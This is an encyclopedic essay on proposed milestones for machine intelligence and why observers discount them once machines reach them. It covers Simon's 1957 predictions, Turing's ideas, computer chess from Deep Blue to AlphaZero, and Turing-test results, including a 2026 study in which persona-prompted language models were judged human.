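# Proposed milestones for machine intelligence and why they are discounted once reached

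## The proposed tests and the pattern of discounting

Since the first computers, people have proposed milestones for machine intelligence, meaning feats that would show a machine to be intelligent, such as beating the world chess champion, passing for human in conversation or proving a new theorem. Machines have now achieved most of the famous ones. After each success, many observers discounted the milestone, deciding that it had required less intelligence than they had thought. This tendency is usually called the AI effect.

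Money now depends on such judgements. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning, as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights last until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify the declaration. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard asked how the panel would decide, since the standard had changed with every advance so far.

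### Three remaining candidates

In September 2024 the American blogger Scott Alexander looked for milestones that nobody had yet discounted, and found few. His essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, responded to the release of two systems built on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. One of the systems, the AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana, was an early agent, meaning a model that takes many steps on its own using tools such as a code interpreter. Alexander named three remaining candidates and guessed what would happen to each.

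- An AI writes a publishable scientific paper all on its own. Alexander forecast that the AI Scientist would improve a little over a few years, that one of its papers would "sneak over a real journal's publication threshold", and that nobody would be convinced of anything.
- An AI invents a new technology. His forecast was that someone would train an AI on past technologies, have it generate a million ideas, filter them, and end up with "a slightly better jet engine". Everyone would then call the result meaningless.
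- The same AI does poetry, chess, mathematics and music. Here Alexander made no forecast. He thought it might already have happened, and added that he could not keep track.

Each of the two forecasts combines a prediction about machines with a prediction about people, and either can come true without the other. "Nobody" and "everyone" are best read as describing prevailing opinion, since a single exception would refute them if taken literally. Alexander also imagined marginal successes, a paper that barely meets the standard and a jet engine that is only slightly better. A major invention that impressed people would therefore not refute his forecast about the engine, while one that people dismissed would be a stronger result than he predicted.

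Alexander listed milestones that, in his view, had already been reached "in the most ambiguous way possible". They included chess, conversation, art, poetry, novel proofs, hard scientific problems, and a machine that someone could fall in love with. Another came from his philosophy classes around 2004, where a popular view was that if a computer claimed to be conscious, and nobody had deliberately programmed it to, the claim was probably true. Alexander wrote that language models without corporate filters make this claim constantly, and that people laugh it off as imitation. They have a decent argument, since a system trained on countless people's descriptions of their inner lives can make the claim whether or not it is conscious. The students of 2004 were presumably not picturing such a system. Alexander attributed the whole pattern to a mixture of shallow tricks, human vanity and a concept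 of intelligence that does not hold up when examined.

Somebody who proposes a milestone commits beforehand to what reaching it would mean, so a later change of mind is visible. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems, and people can argue later about what a score means.

### The predictions of 1957

Such lists are nearly as old as the field. On 14 November 1957 the social scientist Herbert Simon gave a speech at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The speech was about problems that have no clear numerical goal or no workable step-by-step method of solution. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search, and Simon and Newell believed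 they had begun to program computers to do the same.

In the extracts quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they admit that their evidence was thin. They cited their own program for finding proofs in logic, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint. Simon based four predictions for the next ten years on these examples.

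The deadline passed in 1967. When Stewart (1994) brought up AI researchers' rosy predictions in *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni*, Simon defended his own and conceded only the one about chess.

| Prediction, as printed in 1958 | Simon's restatement in 1994 | Simon's verdict in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | A computer would be chess champion of the world | Wrong "by a factor of four": 40 years, not 10 |
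| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | A computer would prove a significant theorem | Came true in time |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer would compose music of aesthetic interest | Came true in time |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | Most psychological theories would take the form of programs | Came true in time, with room to quibble about "most" |

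The revised date for chess was exactly right, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The other verdicts are much too generous. When Simon retold the prediction about a theorem, he left out the requirement that it be new, and he named no theorem that met the original description. The proof-finding program had worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had proved decades before. For music, he told Stewart that he had played recordings of the Illinois compositions to several professional musicians without identifying the pieces, and that they found them "aesthetically interesting". Hiding the composer was good practice, but the prediction required critics to accept that the music had considerable value, and several musicians finding it interesting doesn't meet that requirement. Simon had also told the banquet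 in 1957 that a competent judge already found the Illinois music aesthetically interesting, so by the standard he used in 1994, the prediction had come true before he made it.

Complaints about moving goalposts are usually about sceptics who make a test harder after a machine has passed it, but here a believer made the test easier. Both are possible because phrases such as "considerable aesthetic value" are so open to the judge's interpretation.

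The psychology prediction is the only one about what psychologists, rather than machines, would do. Simon meant it seriously. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote a later statement in which he denied that the mind as computer was a metaphor. He considered programs that simulate thought to be psychological theories with the same standing as the equations of physics.

Simon predicted the four feats to show how fast the range of thinking machines would grow, not to propose tests of whether machines could think. He told his audience in Pittsburgh that thinking machines already existed. When a philosopher working on the Turing test asked him for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied by email that the predictions had nothing to do with that test, called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). It was mostly later readers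 who treated the predictions as tests.

Simon thought that critics treated his field unfairly. In biology, he told Stewart, researchers demonstrate mutations in fruit flies and everyone accepts that the lesson extends to human genes. But when people hear that a computer plays pretty good chess, they ask, "But can it do hopscotch?" He complained that they refused to generalise beyond whatever the machine had just done.

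### The history of an observation

Alan Turing described the mechanism in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, before there was any success to discount. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot drew attention to the passage in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence. Two people might therefore disagree about the same object because one of them had found out the rules it followed.

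He illustrated the point with chess. A "paper machine" is a set of written rules that a person carries out with pencil and paper, and Turing thought it easy to devise one that played "a not very bad game". A weak player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or an operator following the rules. The first player may find it hard to tell which. Turing wrote that he had done a less tidy version of this experiment. The first player might well see intelligence in the machine, but the operator, who applies every rule by hand, has no reason to.

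Later versions of the idea came from people in or close to AI research, and they combine two claims. The first is that people stop calling a technique AI once it works. The second is that people stop thinking a task takes intelligence once a machine can do it. In ADS-L's *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, a researcher for the website Quote Investigator traced the first claim to 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems that computers cannot yet solve properly.

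The best-known statement of this pattern is Tesler's theorem, usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler worded it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dated it to about 1970. His wording is about intelligence itself rather than the field of AI. He had in mind people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must then conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

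According to passages in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, made both claims. Her claim about discounting was that a chorus of critics greeted each new program, whether it played good checkers or solved simple informal problems, with the words "that's not thinking". Her "odd paradox" is about the field, whose useful programs soon became part of any business or science that could use them, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they had failed to solve. The distinction matters when weighing evidence, because a bank that stops calling its cheque reader AI may only be following marketing fashion, which doesn't show whether anyone ever thought that reading cheques took intelligence.

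The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an account close to Turing's in 2002: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." After that, he said, people call it just a computation. For Brooks and Turing, people discount an achievement once they understand how it works, whereas for Tesler they discount it because a machine did it. If nobody can explain how a machine works, Tesler's account implies that people will still discount its achievements, while Turing's implies that they will be slower to do so.

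It is unclear who coined the phrase "AI effect". Tesler attributed the name only to "others". Wikipedia reports that Edward Geist, in a 2016 article, credited John McCarthy, who also named the field of artificial intelligence. This evidence is late and second-hand. Another reason for caution is that many writers credit McCarthy with a similar saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", but the earliest attribution listed in ADS-L dates from October 2011, after his death.

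All of these remarks are limited as evidence because they are recollections, mostly by people whose own work the critics were belittling. No one who made them counted how many observers changed their minds or checked what the critics had believed beforehand.

### Sufficient and necessary tests

Whether someone has moved the goalposts depends on whether the test was meant to be sufficient or only necessary. Driving alone across a busy city for an hour without trouble is a sufficient test of whether someone can drive. An examiner who watched a candidate do this and then denied that the candidate could drive would owe us an explanation. An eyesight check is only a necessary test. People who fail it should not drive, but those who pass may never have driven, so an examiner who doubts that they can drive doesn't have to explain why.

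Much of the quarrel over milestones arises because people don't say whether they mean a test to be necessary or sufficient for intelligence. Alexander summarizes the history as people promising to believe in machine intelligence once a machine does X, which assumes that every X was meant as a sufficient test. But a critic who said only that an intelligent machine would have to play chess breaks no promise by not accepting a chess-playing machine as intelligent.

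Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, is hard to classify. Many commentators read it as a definition of thinking, which would make doing well on it both necessary and sufficient. Proudfoot rejected this reading because Turing said in a 1952 radio broadcast that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need to agree on a definition. The philosopher James Moor proposed that a pass is good evidence of intelligence, but that later evidence can overturn that verdict. On his reading, a person who withdraws the verdict after learning more about the machine may simply be reasoning well. Proudfoot objected that Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", which to her meant that the observer's response is part of what makes a thing intelligent. If she is right, there is no fact separate from that response for the evidence to support, and the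 two people in Turing's example need not be disagreeing about any fact.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that finds every reply in an enormous stored table. It would converse perfectly, but few people would want to call it intelligent, which is one reason to resist calling any conversation test sufficient. Remarks in Turing's broadcast suggest an answer, that nobody could build such a table and that searching it would take years. This addresses the practical worry but not the principle that the method behind a performance can matter as well as the performance.

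### The opposite error

People also give machines too much credit. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by repeating the user's statements back, often as questions. When a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here," it replied "Your boyfriend made you come here." Weizenbaum was dismayed that ordinary people began to attribute understanding to the program after using it very briefly. The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is there is now called the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take as a sign that the machine is grateful.

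Someone who believes ELIZA is intelligent, then learns how the script works and stops believing it, is right to discount the achievement. This change of mind looks just like the one AI researchers complain about, so the fact that people changed their minds doesn't show whether they were right to.

It is uncertain how many people ELIZA fooled. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", noticed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, and she thought they wanted to keep up the illusion. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, argued that longer sessions usually turned into play, with users either trying to make the program produce nonsense or helping it stay coherent. People who avoid a program's weak points have some idea of where they are, so a long and friendly session with ELIZA is poor evidence that the user was fooled.

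## Beating the world chess champion

The rules of chess determine who has won, so people can argue only about what a win means. It is harder to say how well ELIZA did, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as success.

### What people expected of a chess machine

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how a computer could play chess. He thought it was a good problem to start with, partly because people generally believed that playing well required thinking. If a machine played well, he argued, they would have to either admit that machines might think or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", though he did not say which he would do.

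In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. That comes close to proposing chess as a sufficient test of intelligence.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis remembered finding this far-fetched even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might have coloured his memory.

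Shannon worried that his own method relied too much on "brute force" calculation, examining huge numbers of positions instead of judging which ones deserved attention. But he also advised programmers not to copy human players and to choose a strategy that suited the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at analysis. Programmers took this advice further than he did. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers began to lose interest in chess in the 1970s, when brute-force programs started to dominate. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) noted that a machine called Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster, but with millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster needed. Researchers were therefore discounting chess well before a machine beat the champion, although programs were already improving quickly at the time.

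### How Deep Blue chose a move

A conventional chess program builds a branching tree of possible games by listing its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. Since it cannot follow every branch to checkmate, it stops somewhere and scores the positions it has reached with a formula called an evaluation function. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with half a point off for each badly placed pawn and a tenth of a point added for each available move. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

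Chess is difficult for a computer because the tree of possible moves is so large. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side leads to 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and three moves by each side lead to 30⁶, or 729 million. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could have scored all of these in under four seconds. Looking one move further for each side multiplies the work by 900, which would have taken Deep Blue almost an hour, while tournament rules allowed an average of three minutes per move.

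Alpha-beta pruning makes the tree smaller without changing the choice of move. Shannon drew a small tree in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first move. A program that checks every reply scores nine positions. With pruning, the program first scores all three replies to the first move and finds that the move guarantees White +1. If the first reply it checks to the second move scores −7, it can skip the other two, because Black can already make that move worse for White than the first one. If the first reply it checks to the third move also scores below +1, it can skip two more replies and score only five positions in total.

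The technique saves the most work when the program examines the strongest moves first. With perfect ordering, it examines about 54,000 positions instead of the 729 million in the larger example, and can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same amount of work. Newell and Simon invented the technique, as did McCarthy and two others independently, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

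Deep Blue combined this kind of search with special hardware. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an older type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. The 1997 version had 480 custom chips, 16 on each of its 30 linked computers. Each chip could generate moves, score positions and control part of the search. By then the designers cared about more than speed and tried to build in every evaluation term they could find in chess books.

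The machine also searched some lines much further than others. A program that stops searching in the middle of an exchange may score the position as a queen ahead when the opponent is about to take a queen back, so it needs to follow such sequences until the position settles. Deep Blue used a database of grandmaster games for the opening, and endgame tables that gave the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces. Brute force was only part of the explanation Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) gave for the machine's success. They listed the chip and the massive parallelism, but also the search extensions, the complex evaluation function and the database of games.

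### The two matches

Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. IBM then doubled the machine's processing power, and Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. The last game reflected poorly on both sides. According to a 1997 essay on the Washington Examiner website, Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order, and the machine's opening library contained the moves to exploit the mistake. The essayist still did not discount the match, and saw in the second game a "lightning flash that shows us the terrors to come".

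Kasparov may have given Deep Blue too much credit during the rematch. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* recounts that an apparently illogical sacrifice left him wondering whether a human had interfered or the machine had shown real ingenuity. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, revealed much later that the move was a glitch.

Deep Blue's one-point win over six games is weak evidence that it was a better player than Kasparov. Later programs removed the doubt about whether computers could outplay the best humans. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters.

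### The brute-force objection

Hofstadter changed his view of chess before any machine had won a match against the world champion. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won just one game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that a program could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He had once ranked chess equal to music and literature as a creative pursuit, but now he ranked it below them because he believed they required a soul.

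Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind, even though doing so looks like a clear example of moving the goalposts. He had predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and Deep Blue was on its way to proving him wrong. He could either conclude that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, which was plainly false, or give up his belief about chess, and he was right to give it up. The mistake should also have made him less confident about what music and literature require, but he gave no sign of that in the interview.

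Davis tried to save more of Hofstadter's forecast. He called it thoroughly disproved, and pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But he thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program beat human players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year. If the point does not depend on who wins, Kasparov's 1996 victory was never much of an argument for Hofstadter's view.

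Other people interviewed in 1996 disagreed about what the word "thinking" covers. Simon was willing to apply it to Deep Blue because the program discarded useless possibilities as well as calculated, although he admitted that he had expected selectivity, rather than brute force, to let machines match people. The philosopher John Searle replied that a machine that beats us at chess is no more important than a pocket calculator that beats us at sums. He said that human intelligence requires consciousness. No chess result could answer this objection, because it does not concern how a program searches.

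Kasparov's own opinion of Deep Blue fell. After his win in 1996, he and his adviser Frederic Friedel said it was the first machine in which they had sensed signs of artificial intelligence. In 2010 he wrote that it was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", and that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. He recalled that AI researchers were pleased with the victory but dismayed by the method, because they had hoped for a machine with human creativity and intuition.

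In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy complained about what the field had failed to learn from chess. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing. Early programs discarded unpromising moves, as people do, but programmers largely abandoned this when faster computers could examine every move. (A footnote adds that Deep Blue apparently did discard some moves deep in the search tree.) People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each separately. McCarthy thought they would play almost as well as usual on a board 32 squares wide, while programs would be unable to search deeply. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation,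 so that programmers would have to find better ideas. McCarthy was judging Deep Blue's value as an experiment, so one can accept all of his criticism and still think that Deep Blue was intelligent.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave the best reply to the brute-force objection in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He too thought Deep Blue unintelligent, because it was too narrow to recognise or pick up a chess piece, or to discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it lacked intelligence because it searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and a single neuron presumably shows no intelligence either. An intelligent computer would therefore look just as blind to anyone who examined its individual steps.

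McDermott also asked people how they knew that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. But people are unaware of most of what happens in their minds. McDermott imagined a grandmaster who unconsciously compares the board with 10,000 studied positions. When the right one comes to mind, we call it insight, but if a computer did the same, we would see it working laboriously through the list. This argument weakens the evidence from an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which Shannon cited. A chess master thinking aloud considered only 44 positions before choosing a move, but de Groot could count only the positions the master was able to report. Even so, McDermott agreed that grandmasters probably do not search as Deep Blue did.

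McDermott called the machine a "little bit" intelligent. He wrote that denying it really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same image a year earlier to reach the opposite conclusion. He compared flying to playing chess and flapping to thinking, so a machine could do the first without the second. McDermott compared flying to thinking, and treated flapping as only the human way of doing it. The image cannot settle the dispute, because each man had already decided whether thinking is a result or a way of getting one. McDermott did show that mindless steps can add up to something intelligent, but it does not follow that any method with good results is intelligent, and Block's imaginary table of replies is still a reason to doubt it.

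McDermott's remark about picking up a piece is an instance of Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In the matches against Kasparov, a member of the IBM team had to move Deep Blue's pieces. A common explanation for the paradox is that evolution has refined sight and movement over many millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky added that we are least aware of what our minds do best. People proposed chess as a milestone because it is hard for them, but that difficulty turned out to be a poor guide to how much intelligence a machine would need. To that extent, people who discounted Deep Blue's win were correcting a mistake in the choice of test.

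### AlphaZero as a test of the objection

If people discounted Deep Blue because of its brute force, they should think more highly of a program that wins with much less searching. The first candidates were programs that played Go, the East Asian board game. In 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo had suggested Go as the next "arbitrary measure". McCarthy expected Go to require the abilities that chess programmers had abandoned, since a player can have up to 361 moves to choose from. The first two moves can be played in almost 130,000 ways.

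According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could write down successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them. AlphaGo, from Google-owned DeepMind, learned at first from game records. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, carried the method over to chess. Their program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search follows moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much, and the program favours the moves that the search visited most often. Training on self-play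 games then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, to which Silver and colleagues add a penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the actual result, v is the forecast, πₐ is the probability the search gave to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave it. The first term shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the second shrinks as the network's probabilities get closer to the search's. The network gradually learns to produce directly what previously took a search to find, so each new search starts from better guesses.

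In 100 games against Stockfish, a conventional champion program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero concentrated on promising lines, as Shannon had proposed long before, and Silver and colleagues called this approach arguably more "human-like". Even so, at a minute a move it could examine 4.8 million positions, while de Groot's master reported 44. Much of the heavy computing had also moved into training, when DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

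Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish so that it could play without search. To choose a move, their program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorisation cannot explain its strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But its skill still came from search. Stockfish used search to produce the evaluations, which would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor. In the paper's tournament, AlphaZero was rated 2470 with search and 1992 or lower without it.

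A network trained on self-play data can also learn to play without search. The BT4 network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, picks each move in a single pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it won all five games against a player rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level. The strongest programs still benefit from search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search. Stockfish, too, now scores positions with a neural network.

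Kasparov thought better of AlphaZero than of Deep Blue. In a 2018 editorial for *Science*, he credited it with "superior understanding" and called it the embodiment of "work smarter, not harder". He had called Deep Blue an alarm clock, but he now wrote that machines could be experts, not merely tools for experts. This is what we would expect if the objection to Deep Blue was its use of brute force. It also fits Turing's suggestion that we see less intelligence in what we can explain, since Kasparov noted that AlphaZero's play was still hard to explain. But he is only one observer, and he admitted he was pleased that the program had a dynamic style like his own. He still described chess as a closed system, and he did not call AlphaZero intelligent.

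The broader discounting of chess as a milestone seems to have continued after AlphaZero. Seven years later, Alexander included chess in a list of milestones that machines had reached only ambiguously. AlphaZero's reduced searching could not satisfy Searle, who wanted consciousness, and only partly provided the breadth that McDermott found missing. The same algorithm mastered chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and none of the copies could hold a conversation about the games they played.

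## Passing for human in conversation, and the pronoun test meant to replace it

According to Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing was happy with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949. That year his critics, among them the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess because it was a matter of following rules, and insisted on mastery of human language. Turing published his conversation test the following year. If Gonçalves is right, that test replaced a milestone that people had discounted before any machine reached it.

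### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends, the machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

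The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, giving 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing did not remark on the error. Shortly afterwards, he noted that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, which implies that a machine must get some sums wrong to pass for a man.

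Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A machine could fulfil this forecast even if interrogators were right 70% of the time, when guessing would make them right 50% of the time. Many people later treated the figure as a pass mark, under which a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges, but Turing did not offer it as one. In a 1952 radio broadcast, described in Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts are easiest to reconcile if the 1950 one described a partial success.

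He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Like Simon's prediction about psychology, this was a forecast about people. Most commentators agree that no computer met the 70% figure by 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the forecast about how people would speak more favorably, because by then people in many circles could at least discuss the possibility of thinking machines.

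Turing did not treat success at the game as necessary for thinking. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly, but replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. In her entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Proudfoot concludes that he regarded success as sufficient for thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats success as evidence, as Moor did, but adds that the strength of the evidence depends on how long the questioning lasted, how skilled the interrogators were and how many sessions they held. This view fits Turing's talk of percentages better than the view that success is sufficient. He never said how much a given score should raise our confidence, so people who agree about the result of a contest can still disagree about how strongly it suggests that the machine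 thinks.

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each had five sessions of five minutes, and in every session they typed to a person and a program at the same time. One of the five programs, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced ten of the judges that it was human. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a machine had passed the test for the first time.

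The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30%, so nine judges would not have been enough. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* gives the program's earlier scores as 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012.

Critics focused on the character. Vladimir Veselov, who led the program's development, explained that a boy of that age could claim to know anything but could reasonably be ignorant of a great deal. The critics summarised in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) saw the boy's age as a way to mask odd replies. The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the judges, complained in Communications of the ACM that five minutes was too short and that chatbot makers relied on simple tricks. He had found one of his own conversations easy to judge because, when he asked about the situation in Ukraine, his partner offered to work on the question and get back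 to him the next day.

Turing would probably have allowed the Goostman character. He said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", and Proudfoot points out in IEEE Spectrum that these could include posing as a foreigner. She still denied that Goostman had passed. The better objection is that two-thirds of the judges were not fooled, and that the pass mark came from a misreading of Turing's forecast. People who dismissed the result therefore did not need to change the standard. Veselov himself claimed little for his program, and told a reporter that it simply imitated a human, according to RUSSOFT's *Did 'Eugene Goostman' Pass the Turing Test?* (2014).

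### Language models in the three-player game

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) reported the first convincing pass in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They circulated their results in 2025 and published them the next year with a longer test added. They used Turing's three-player format because it is harder for the machine than the two-player version common in earlier studies. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier three-player trials with older language models, interrogators had correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

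Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator messaged both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The final data covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

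Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The basic prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and details that the human players would know. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included the older GPT-4o and a version of ELIZA for comparison. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

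| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who could not tell the witnesses apart would pick the machine as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona was picked significantly more often than that in both groups. Strictly speaking, a score of 73% means that the interrogators could tell the difference but drew the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also seem more human than others, so a machine can seem more human than most people, just as it might write better code. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker, because its score was not significantly different from 50%, and the test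 could have missed a real difference. ELIZA's low score gives the LLaMa result some support, since it shows that the interrogators could spot a poor imitation.

The table also shows why 30% is a bad pass mark, since even ELIZA nearly reached it with the Prolific group. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. They were comparing each witness with their idea of a chatbot as well as of a person.

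One objection to the result is that it depended on a persona prompt written by a person, which raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen argue that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a model without any would identify itself as an AI. They concede that the models could not easily work out how to seem human, even when told what the game was. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguished the ability to appear human from the ability "to figure out what it would take". The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

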